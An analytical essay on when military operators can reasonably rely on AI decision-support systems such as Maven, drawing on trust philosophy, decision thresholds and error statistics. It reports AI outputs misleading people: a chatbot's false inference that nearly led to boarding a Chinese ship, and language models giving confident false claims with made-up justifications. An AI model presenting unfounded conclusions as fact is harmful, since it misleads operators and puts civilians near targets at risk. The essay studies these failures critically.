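# When an Operator Can Reasonably Trust an AI Decision-Support System in Military Use

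## Military decision-support systems and the operator's position

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person an assessment, forecast or recommendation, but leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in satellite images, assess threats, write intelligence reports and compare plans of attack. The operator, who may be an analyst watching a drone feed, a targeting officer or a commander, receives the output and must either act on it or pass it on. Operators are accountable for what follows but can rarely repeat the analysis themselves, so they need to know when they can reasonably trust the system, and on what grounds.

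*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces military decision-support systems to the 1970s, when designers relied on intricate decision trees. A traditional program might use an aircraft's fuel and speed to calculate how far it can fly, and the same input would always give the same answer. With machine learning, developers instead train a system on many examples, and it adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit them. These systems cope better with messy material, such as video or intercepted speech. But no engineer has written down the rule a system uses to tell a missile launcher from a lorry, so nobody can simply look it up.

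An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision-support system, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. This is the International Committee of the Red Cross definition, as used in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). With a decision-support system, a person must act on the output before any force is used, and the software need not be connected to a weapon. How much that person contributes varies a great deal. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn of operators who become "rubber stamps". Where that happens, the practical difference between the two kinds of system is smaller than the formal one.

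### The path of a recommendation

The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to search drone video by computer. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reconstructs how the system works from public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and the reporting of the journalist Katrina Manson. Suppose a missile launcher is standing at the edge of a wood.

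Satellites, drones and radars record the area, and other equipment intercepts communications. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven in 2024 and has reportedly added many since. Many military sensors produce data in incompatible formats, and analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes from printouts. Maven combines the sources on one map, which engineers call fusion.

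In the next step, classification, computer-vision models trained on millions of labelled images search the pictures for objects of interest. A yellow box on the analyst's screen marks a potential target, while blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

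A confirmed launcher can be added to a list of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that since late 2024, when Maven gained a large language model (Anthropic's Claude), commanders have been able to generate such lists by type of target and rank them by strategic importance. Another component proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles for the strike. An officer compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, and can order the attack from the same screen. Sensors monitor the result, and the software can use damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

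People confirm the label, select the target, choose the weapon and give the order, and thousands more earlier labelled the images used to train the first models. The same people seldom carry out every step, and each person works largely from what the previous step produced. A commander choosing between two aircraft is probably looking at a launcher symbol on a map, and may never see the blurred shape that an analyst confirmed. Some of the earlier checks may be disappearing. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced image-recognition models for Maven, announced in March 2026 that by June the system would send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involvement in preparing or sending it.

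### Three kinds of output

Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. The same is true within a single decision-support system. Nadibaidze and colleagues classify these systems by function as descriptive, predictive or prescriptive, but an operator deciding whether to believe an output will find it more useful to ask how anyone could discover that it was wrong.

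"This is a launcher" is an identification. It concerns something present now, and another sensor or a closer look can often settle the matter.

Summaries of reports, and inferences from them, are harder to check. They often concern facts that a camera can't show, such as what a ship is carrying or who someone works for, so checking them means going back to the underlying material. Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme, reportedly scored people in Pakistan by how strongly their phone records and travel suggested that they were couriers for terrorist groups, so even a high and precise-looking score was a guess about whether someone was a courier.

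In spring 2026, a chatbot's false inference nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays CNN's account of an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific who used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with secret intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard report format, and the officials who received it treated it as ordinary intelligence. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before anyone looked closely enough to discover the chatbot's role. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

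Plans and forecasts raise a further difficulty because the facts that would confirm them do not yet exist when the operator must decide. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguish predictions based on physical laws, such as a missile's path, from predictions about people. They point out that forecasters lack accurate models and directly observed data for human behavior, and that some uncertainty about what an enemy will do remains however good the software becomes.

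One strike can depend on several judgements at once, and a correct identification can make a false inference seem more credible. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells the survivor's account that the three men inside were labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection was not evidence of whether its occupants were hostile.

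### Systems in use and the scale of adoption

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran, began between those two dates, on 28 February. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS count cited by Al-Monitor (2026). The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. Classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent from one month to the next, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. On one day users consumed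 about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

All of these figures measure activity. Officials credit Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets, but the total does not show how many the software proposed, how many proposals operators rejected, or how many targets were correctly labeled. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

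Israel used AI throughout its May 2021 campaign in Gaza, which its armed forces called the first AI war. By then they had put their data on armed groups in Gaza onto a single platform. Journalists have since described two systems used in the Gaza war that began in October 2023: the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which scores individuals by how likely they are to belong to armed groups. Israeli officers reportedly took Lavender to be right about 90 per cent of the time. The Israeli military disputes this account of Lavender and calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

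Delta, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence created with NATO partners, is closer to a shared live map. Commanders combine its information with other intelligence to decide where to attack. Nadibaidze and colleagues, writing in September 2024, could not establish how often Ukrainian forces used Delta or with what results.

US policy now pushes for wider and faster use. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces on 9 January 2026 to become "AI-first". One of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support from campaign planning to the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models. More than 1.3 million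 had used it within about five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. Hegseth also wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and future funding is to depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

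### The case for the systems, and the worries

Sensors record more than people can review. By 2019 American drones had gathered more than four million hours of video in the Middle East, and some footage from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched during those wars. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalls that before his colleagues had AI tools, they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Under these conditions, material that software does not screen first often goes unexamined.

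People also make mistakes when they do look, or forget to look again. US officials blamed out-of-date intelligence, a human failing, for the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. Whitworth has claimed that his agency's models meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. If he is right, that is a good reason to use them for identification, though it has no bearing on inferences or forecasts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, makes a broader argument. In a conference speech reported by Breaking Defense, he said that humans and machines both make mistakes when working alone, and that a team in which each checks the other should make fewer.

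In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. But the comparison is about how much work a cell can do, and a cell of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Critics worry about the speed. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become a formality because people rely on the machine's output. The CSET researchers add that language models can produce false information in confident language, along with made-up justifications for it.

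Advocates also claim that AI spares civilians by making targeting more accurate. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi found no evidence of this effect in early American use of AI in Somalia and reported that civilian harm rose. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the rise does not show that the software was to blame. Advocates have not yet offered enough evidence that AI spared civilians in those years.

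### The operator's predicament

Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If 20 people divided them equally and worked without a break, they would have 72 seconds for each one. That rate is a maximum, and operators in the Iran war may well have had longer, but it illustrates how easily the software can produce recommendations faster than people can check them.

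The operator also cannot see what data the models were trained on, such as whether the images included this type of launcher under netting in snow. An operator would want to know this because the CSET researchers warn that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. Under the January strategy, the model may also be only a few weeks old. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their work for it after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic is challenging that decision in court. The language model behind an operator's screen could change while the screen looks the same. The officials who prepared to board the Chinese ship did not at first know that they were relying on a chatbot.

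Operators often do not learn afterward whether a recommendation was correct. A drone feed after a strike can show that a building has collapsed, but it may not show who was inside or whether the intelligence about them was true. An operator can therefore approve many recommendations and receive confirmation or correction on only a few.

Responsibility stays with people throughout. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also recalls, according to The Decoder, that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts.

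## Trust, trustworthiness and reasonable reliance

An operator who says "I trust this system" may mean that she feels confident in it, that it is a good system, or that she is acting on its recommendations. She can feel confident in a poor system or ignore a good one. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the agent fails. It treats reliance as behaviour. An operator relies on a recommendation by letting it settle or shift a decision.

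Operators' trust in a system often does not match their use of it. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but not use it because using it takes more effort than it saves. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) describes the reverse case, "reliance without trust", in which people depend on a system they trust little or not at all. An analyst who is under orders to use the software and has no colleague to ask may be in that position.

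Relying on automation too much or too little can do damage. Lee and See call the first misuse and the second disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system and its surroundings, regardless of how anyone feels about them. It is also relative to a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as generally a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives a military example in which peacekeepers may find a highly lethal attack drone deeply untrustworthy, while a unit fighting a regular army finds the same drone trustworthy, because their missions differ.

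### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think people can rely on a machine but not trust it. Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by the possibility of betrayal. A broken alarm clock may disappoint its owner, but it cannot betray anyone. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies this distinction to AI. Ryan argues that someone who trusts another person is confident that the person will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they do not. The truster could also feel betrayed, and assumes that the other person acts from goodwill or obligation. AI can meet the first three conditions, but it has no feelings and nobody can hold it responsible, so it cannot meet the conditions of betrayal and motive. People can only calculate that the machine will probably perform, which Ryan calls reliance.

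One reply, in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is that people do attribute intentions to AI, so "reliance" fails to describe how they relate to it. That may be true of their psychology, but people can attribute intentions to things that have none, and the reply does not show that they are right about AI. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) more usefully separates reliance on the technology from trust in its supplier. In *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) drop the requirement of a motive and treat positive expectations about how the AI will behave as enough for trust.

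It matters little to an operator whether reliance on AI is called trust. Ryan accepts that people can rely on AI, and reliance can have good or bad grounds, so the thinner sense of trust used by Balis and O'Neill is adequate here. But Ryan also warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it, which is a serious concern in a targeting cell. Questions about honesty and motive still arise there about people, such as the supplier who decides which test failures to report and the superior who wants more targets by morning.

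### What the operator relies on

Suppose the software labels a shape at the edge of a wood as a missile launcher. The operator might rely on that one label, on the software's general ability to find launchers, or on the whole arrangement of sensors, software, analysts and procedures that put the symbol on the map. Evidence about one of these can mislead the operator about another. For example, a model that is usually right may still be wrong about this shape, and a mediocre model may do no harm in a headquarters where a second sensor and an analyst with enough time catch most of its mistakes.

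Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person trusts each function of a system separately. This matters more when one screen shows the output of several functions. An operator who has watched a vehicle detector succeed for months may therefore trust a paragraph written by a language model in the next window, although the two have almost nothing in common except the display.

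A commander at the end of the chain usually needs to judge the whole arrangement. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) take a similar view of predictions in general in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, arguing that what matters is the reliability of the human and the AI working together under a fixed procedure. Balis and O'Neill look more broadly and name five places where trust can fail: the purpose of the deployment, the data, the processing, the output and the surrounding organisation. They treat the five as multiplicative, so zero trust in one brings the total to zero. This seems too strict about outputs, since an independent check can make up for a weak model, but it is right about purpose, because good data cannot correct for using a system to answer the wrong question.

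Balis and O'Neill also describe how French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army brought in machines to pack their parachutes. The army restored it by requiring a machine's supervisor to jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. This gave the supervisor a strong personal reason to keep the machine working, though the machine itself was unchanged. Targeting software has no easy equivalent, because the people who suffer most from a wrong label are usually those near the target.

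### Why calibrated trust is not enough

Trust is calibrated, in Lee and See's sense, when it matches what the system can do. Designers often aim for calibration, which is a good goal, but an operator's trust can match the system's ability without being reasonable, and reasonable reliance can still end in error. Philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, whose object is trustworthy, from justified trust, which is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence.

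An operator might habitually have about 80 per cent confidence in every machine. If a new model is right 80 per cent of the time, that confidence matches its accuracy only by luck. If an update then halves the model's accuracy, the operator's confidence will stay the same. Lee and See would say that this trust lacks resolution, meaning that it varies little even across large differences in capability.

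An operator can rely on a system reasonably and still get a bad result. Suppose tests on the same terrain showed the model to be right 95 times in 100, and a radar return agrees with its label, but the launcher turns out to be an inflatable decoy. Such errors are bound to happen sometimes, since about 20 of 400 recommendations will be wrong if each has a 95 per cent chance of being right. A reviewing officer who looks only at results would blame this operator and praise one who relied on the system unreasonably but was lucky. The officer can avoid that mistake by applying the legal standard of the reasonable commander, which depends on what the person could have known at the time.

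Good evidence that a system performs one task well may not justify trusting it with another. Lee and See name three bases for trust in automation: its performance, the process by which it works, and its purpose, meaning whether people are using it as its designers intended. Suppose that 95 per cent of the objects a model labels as lorries really are lorries, and that a unit starts treating every lorry it finds near the front as an enemy supply vehicle. The figure is still correct, but it does not measure how many of those lorries belong to the enemy. Maven's detection of the vehicle at Barisha likewise did not show whose vehicle it was. Wood describes a less obvious version of the problem, in which a system reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but takes no account of civilians nearby.

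The hardest case is one in which the system is reliable but the operator has no evidence that it is. Engineers have tested the model thoroughly on images like the ones the operator sees, but the results are classified above the operator's clearance, and nobody has passed on even a summary. The operator accepts the outputs anyway, and they are nearly always correct.

Philosophers disagree about what justifies trust in a system. Internalists require that the reasons be available to the person who trusts, while externalists require only that the trust come from a process that reliably leads to the truth, whether or not the person knows that it does. Both would fault an operator who was right by luck, but they disagree about an operator who relies on a sound but undocumented system. Ferrario and colleagues start from an externalist theory, computational reliabilism, which ties belief in a program's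 output to the program's history and the practices around it.

The externalists have a point, because reasons for trusting can be too many and too subtle for a person to review, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A veteran analyst may sense that a picture is wrong from cues she can't list, and it would be foolish to ignore her for that reason. The standard objection is that people should be able to give reasons for their trust when it exposes them to serious harm. This objection is stronger for an operator, because the operator's trust exposes other people, most of whom never agreed to depend on the software.

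An externalist standard also faces a practical objection. If a second operator has an identical screen and no test results either, but is running a bad model, the two operators cannot tell their situations apart. Neither could follow a rule that required one to rely on the software and the other to refuse. The standard may be right for an inspector who can see both models' records, but it cannot guide an operator without access to them.

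However, an operator does not need to read the test data personally. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) points out that reports on performance can justify trust. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, often without knowing anything about the individual. A certificate could give an operator similar grounds for trust, provided the operator knows who issued it and what uses it covers.

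### How sure the operator needs to be

The strength of evidence an operator needs depends on what happens if the evidence is misleading. Suppose the operator must either recommend a strike on the supposed launcher or hold back. Let p be the probability that it is a launcher, given everything the operator knows. Striking something else is a false positive, with loss C_FP. Holding back from a real launcher is a false negative, with loss C_FN. Assume the right choice has zero loss in either situation.

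The expected cost of striking is then (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of holding back is p × C_FN. Striking is the better choice only if

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong strike is relative to a missed launcher. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 0.99. Suppose p is 0.95 in each of 100 cases, and count each missed launcher as one unit of harm. Holding back every time misses 95 launchers, which is 95 units of harm. Striking every time produces five wrong strikes. At nine units each, they total 45, so striking is better. At ninety-nine units each, they total 495, so holding back is much better.

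By contrast, soldiers can reasonably run for shelter on a warning that is usually false. If a false alarm is a tenth as bad as ignoring a real missile, taking cover is justified once the probability of a real missile exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. An operator can therefore reasonably rely on a system for one decision and not for another, with no change in its accuracy.

There is no agreed figure for how bad either error is, but the formula can also be used in reverse to work out the values that people's conduct implies, which makes those values easier to challenge. For example, anyone who treated the disputed figure of 90 per cent for Lavender's accuracy as sufficient for a strike would be acting as though killing a person wrongly identified as a fighter were at most nine times as bad as sparing a real fighter.

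In the formula, p is the real chance of being right, which may be far from the score the system displays. Balis and O'Neill cite a US Air Force targeting AI with a supposed success rate of 90 per cent and an actual rate of about 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, a strike would pass the test only if hitting the wrong target were less than a third as bad as missing the right one.

Operators can often check again before deciding whether to strike. In the example with p at 0.95 and a ratio of nine, the expected loss is 0.45 units from striking and 0.95 from holding back. A further check that would settle the question is better than either if the loss from checking, including any from delay, is less than 0.45 units. Passing the threshold means only that striking is better than holding back, and an operator with time to spare may do better by checking first.

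### Harms that may not be traded

Many people will object that a family's deaths cannot be weighed against a surviving launcher. Balis and O'Neill write that in matters of life and death "mathematical logic is not sufficient to inform decisions". The simplest way to express this objection in the formula is to make C_FP infinite. The threshold then becomes 1, and no strike could meet it because no identification is ever certain. A pacifist could accept that result, but most critics of targeting software want something narrower than a ban on all strikes.

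The threshold can account for part of what they want. The derivation assumed that a correct strike does no harm, but even a strike on a real launcher may kill people living beside it. If that harm is H, the threshold rises to C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − H), and once H is as large as C_FN, no probability is high enough to justify a strike. Wood similarly argues that the legal principle of proportionality will often forbid a strike that the weapon could carry out without error.

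The rest of the objection concerns who is harmed. The formula adds up harms to different people, but a farmer killed by mistake does not benefit when other strikes protect soldiers. Some moral views therefore rule out certain acts, such as deliberately attacking civilians, whatever the total. No choice of numbers can capture such a rule, so an operator has to apply it first and use the formula only for the options it allows. For those options, the threshold is best read as a minimum. An operator has good reason to hold back if a strike falls short of it, but a strike that passes may still be impermissible on other grounds.

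### The alternative is also fallible

An operator who rejects the software's label has to rely on something else, usually a human analyst, who also makes mistakes. Balis and O'Neill point out that commanders "have trusted fallible humans for millennia" and warn against holding technology to an impossibly high standard. They also expect people to keep demanding more of machines than of one another when lives are at stake. Some extra caution makes sense, since the same model may be used throughout a theatre and repeat one fault everywhere, while two analysts seldom make exactly the same mistake. But if the software makes fewer errors on the task, refusing to use it until it is perfect will mean more wrong strikes.

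Software can outperform the analyst and still not be reliable enough to act on. Suppose 80 per cent of the objects that analysts identify as launchers are launchers, compared with 88 per cent for the software. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, an identification must be at least 90 per cent likely to be correct to justify a strike, so neither is good enough alone. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a human-AI team can outperform both of its members and still perform very poorly. But if the analyst and the software tend to err on different images, the identifications they independently agree on may still be accurate enough.

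Comparing the software with an analyst requires both error rates on the same kind of images. The comparison also depends on what would happen without the software. If nobody would otherwise watch the footage, the fair comparison is with not looking at all. That favours using the software to decide which images a person should examine, but is much less relevant to whether its label is enough for a strike.

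### Measuring appropriate reliance

Experimenters have mostly judged reliance by whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found no agreed way of measuring this. Trust ratings were little help, since people can express great trust in a system that merely agrees with them. Ten of the studies scored only whether the final decision followed correct advice. Another ten also recorded what the person thought before seeing the advice. This second method yields four outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines as follows.

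| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

Researchers exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because they cannot tell whether the advice had any influence. They then calculate how often people switch to the AI's answer when they should, and how often they keep their own when they should.

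This approach is more informative than a trust questionnaire, but it still scores decisions by how they turned out. The careful operator who struck the decoy would count as over-reliant if they had first doubted the label. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose comparing people instead with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses whichever recommendation, the person's or the AI's, has the higher expected payoff. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of following the AI when the two disagree. People can then fall short of the ideal by following the AI too often or too seldom, or by following it in the wrong cases.

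An operator can rely on an AI system at the right rate but in the wrong cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no disagreements between the two, the AI is right 70 times, and the images contain enough detail for an ideal observer to tell which 70. The operator follows the AI 70 times, which is the ideal rate, but the AI is wrong in 20 of those cases. The operator also overrules it in 20 cases where it is right, and so gets 60 answers correct, when always deferring would have given 70. Comparing those scores suggests that the operator is too sceptical, while the 20 wrong recommendations accepted suggest too much faith. Telling the operator to trust the system more, or less, would not address the problem, because the operator needs to learn to recognise the images on which the software fails. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments, they found sources of lost performance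 that the original interpretations had not accounted for.

It is uncertain how far any of these results apply to a military headquarters. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, many of them on tasks outside their expertise. The method also requires analysts to make a first judgement without the advice, but Maven's display puts a yellow box round the potential target before the analyst has decided anything. When she confirms the label, no one can tell from the record whether she recognised a launcher or accepted the box. To find out, a command would have to show its analysts some of the images first without boxes.

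## Past accuracy as a ground for trust

An operator may trust software simply because it is usually right. She assumes that the system has been right at a high rate and that the current case is of the same kind as the cases that produced that rate. If both assumptions are true, the system's current output is probably right too. People trust thermometers this way without knowing how they work, so the argument is attractive for software whose inner workings nobody can follow.

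### Reliability without inspection

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a philosophical version of this argument for computer simulations. A simulation can run far more steps than anyone could check, so if belief in its result required checking them all, nobody would be justified in believing it. Durán and Formanek instead use process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's externalist theory that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced it. In Goldman's example, a good cup from a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to programs, so that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

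Goldman's theory does not require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek partly restore this requirement by holding that a researcher who considers a checking procedure reliable must be able to say why. They name four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations behind it, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree. The third is the history of successful and failed implementations, and the fourth is expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own.

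*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and treats reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases. A track record is only evidence of that propensity. Durán also looks for evidence that a program's categories make scientific sense and that wider communities have examined its results.

A 2016 experiment illustrates why the categories matter. The computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals". It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it ranked one group above the other, which Durán treats as roughly 95 per cent accuracy. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán objects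 that facial features give no grounds for calling anyone a criminal, however well the network sorts the pictures. A targeting system that reproduces an agency's list of "suspicious" people could have the same defect.

Acting on a system's output takes more justification than believing it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend reliability as a reason to trust the output of opaque medical AI, but add that this trust cannot justify action by itself. In targeting, whether a probability is high enough to act on also depends on the stakes.

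### Accuracy when targets are rare

A developer's accuracy figure often does not measure what the operator needs to know, which is how likely a flagged object is to be hostile. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile and 9,900 harmless, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It flags 95 hostile objects and misses five, but it also wrongly flags 495 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged objects are hostile, so the precision is about 16 per cent.

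The software still classifies 95 per cent of the objects correctly. But harmless objects are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are hostile objects. The software is much more reliable about the 9,410 objects it leaves unflagged, since only five of those are hostile. An operator could reasonably use it to decide where not to look first, but would be reckless to strike whatever it flags. Overall accuracy does not show this difference in reliability, and a program that called every object harmless would score 99 per cent.

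In general, let b be the base rate, s the share of hostile objects that the software flags, and f the share of harmless objects that it flags. Then

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

With s at 0.95 and f at 0.05, precision depends on the base rate as follows.

| Hostile objects among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
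| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

Developers often test a system on a set with many targets, because a realistic set would contain too few to learn much from. In Wu and Zhang's photographs, for example, about two people in five were wanted or convicted. Precision measured on such a set will be far higher than precision in an area where targets are rare. Precision will also fall if a commander extends a search from a suspected launch site to a whole province, even if the software is unchanged.

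Further evidence can make up for a low base rate. In the example, a hostile object is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger a flag (0.95 divided by 0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 19. The odds are 1 to 99 before the flag and 19 to 99 after it. A flag from a second sensor with the same error rates would multiply them by 19 again, giving 361 to 99, or a probability of 78 per cent. This holds only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. If the same drainpipe looks like a launch tube to both, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the object is hostile.

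Better software would also help, but only if it were much better. To reach a precision of 90 per cent at this base rate while still finding 95 of the 100 hostile objects, it would have to classify 99.9 per cent of the 9,900 harmless ones correctly, raising only about ten false alarms.

### What a flawless test proves

Suppose a developer reports that the software made no errors in 300 trials. If the trials are independent, a system with a true error rate of e has a (1 − e)³⁰⁰ chance of achieving this. For an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance is about 0.05, or one in twenty. Any higher error rate would make an error-free run less likely still, so statisticians say that the test bounds the error rate at about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

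If a system makes no errors in testing, the upper bound on its error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 flawless trials, and showing that it is below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. Maven can reportedly generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, so an error rate of 1 per cent would mean ten wrong ones every hour.

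The trials also have to test for the errors that matter. If all 300 objects were real launchers, the results put an upper limit on how often the software misses launchers but do not measure false alarms. In the example above, a precision of 90 per cent required a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. To show a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to run the software on about 2,800 harmless objects without a single false alarm.

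A test on 300 pictures does not always amount to 300 independent trials. Frames from one video of one launcher share the same light, angle and background, so the software will probably get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Testers learn little more from them than from a single frame. An operator who hears that the software scored 300 out of 300 should ask how many different vehicles, places and days the tests covered.

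### Whether the case is of the same kind

Even a precisely measured accuracy rate helps the operator only if it applies to the case at hand, and every case belongs to many classes. A shape at the edge of a wood is an object in a satellite image, a vehicle, a vehicle under netting, and a vehicle under netting in snow. Suppose that in testing the software was right about 98 per cent of 900 desert images and 60 per cent of 100 images of snowy woodland. Its overall accuracy is 94.2 per cent, but an operator in snowy woodland who relies on that figure will badly overestimate the software's accuracy there.

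Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these classes the reference-class problem. The narrowest class resembles the case most closely but contains the fewest tests. If the operator keeps adding details, such as the hour, the angle and the make of the netting, she ends up with a class that contains only the present case and no test results. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises this problem as an objection to computational reliabilism. It points out that people can assess reliability at many levels, and that a comparison between a doctor and a machine may favour the doctor at one level and the machine at another. Nobody can therefore follow the rule "defer to whichever is more reliable" without first choosing a level.

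With some judgement, testers can find out which conditions change the error rate and report results separately for those. If the software does equally well at noon and at four o'clock, the operator can ignore the hour. If snow makes a large difference, she should use the result for snow, even though it comes from fewer images and is less certain. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) similarly treats the boundaries within which a machine-learning system is reliable as separate from its performance, and an operator needs to know both.

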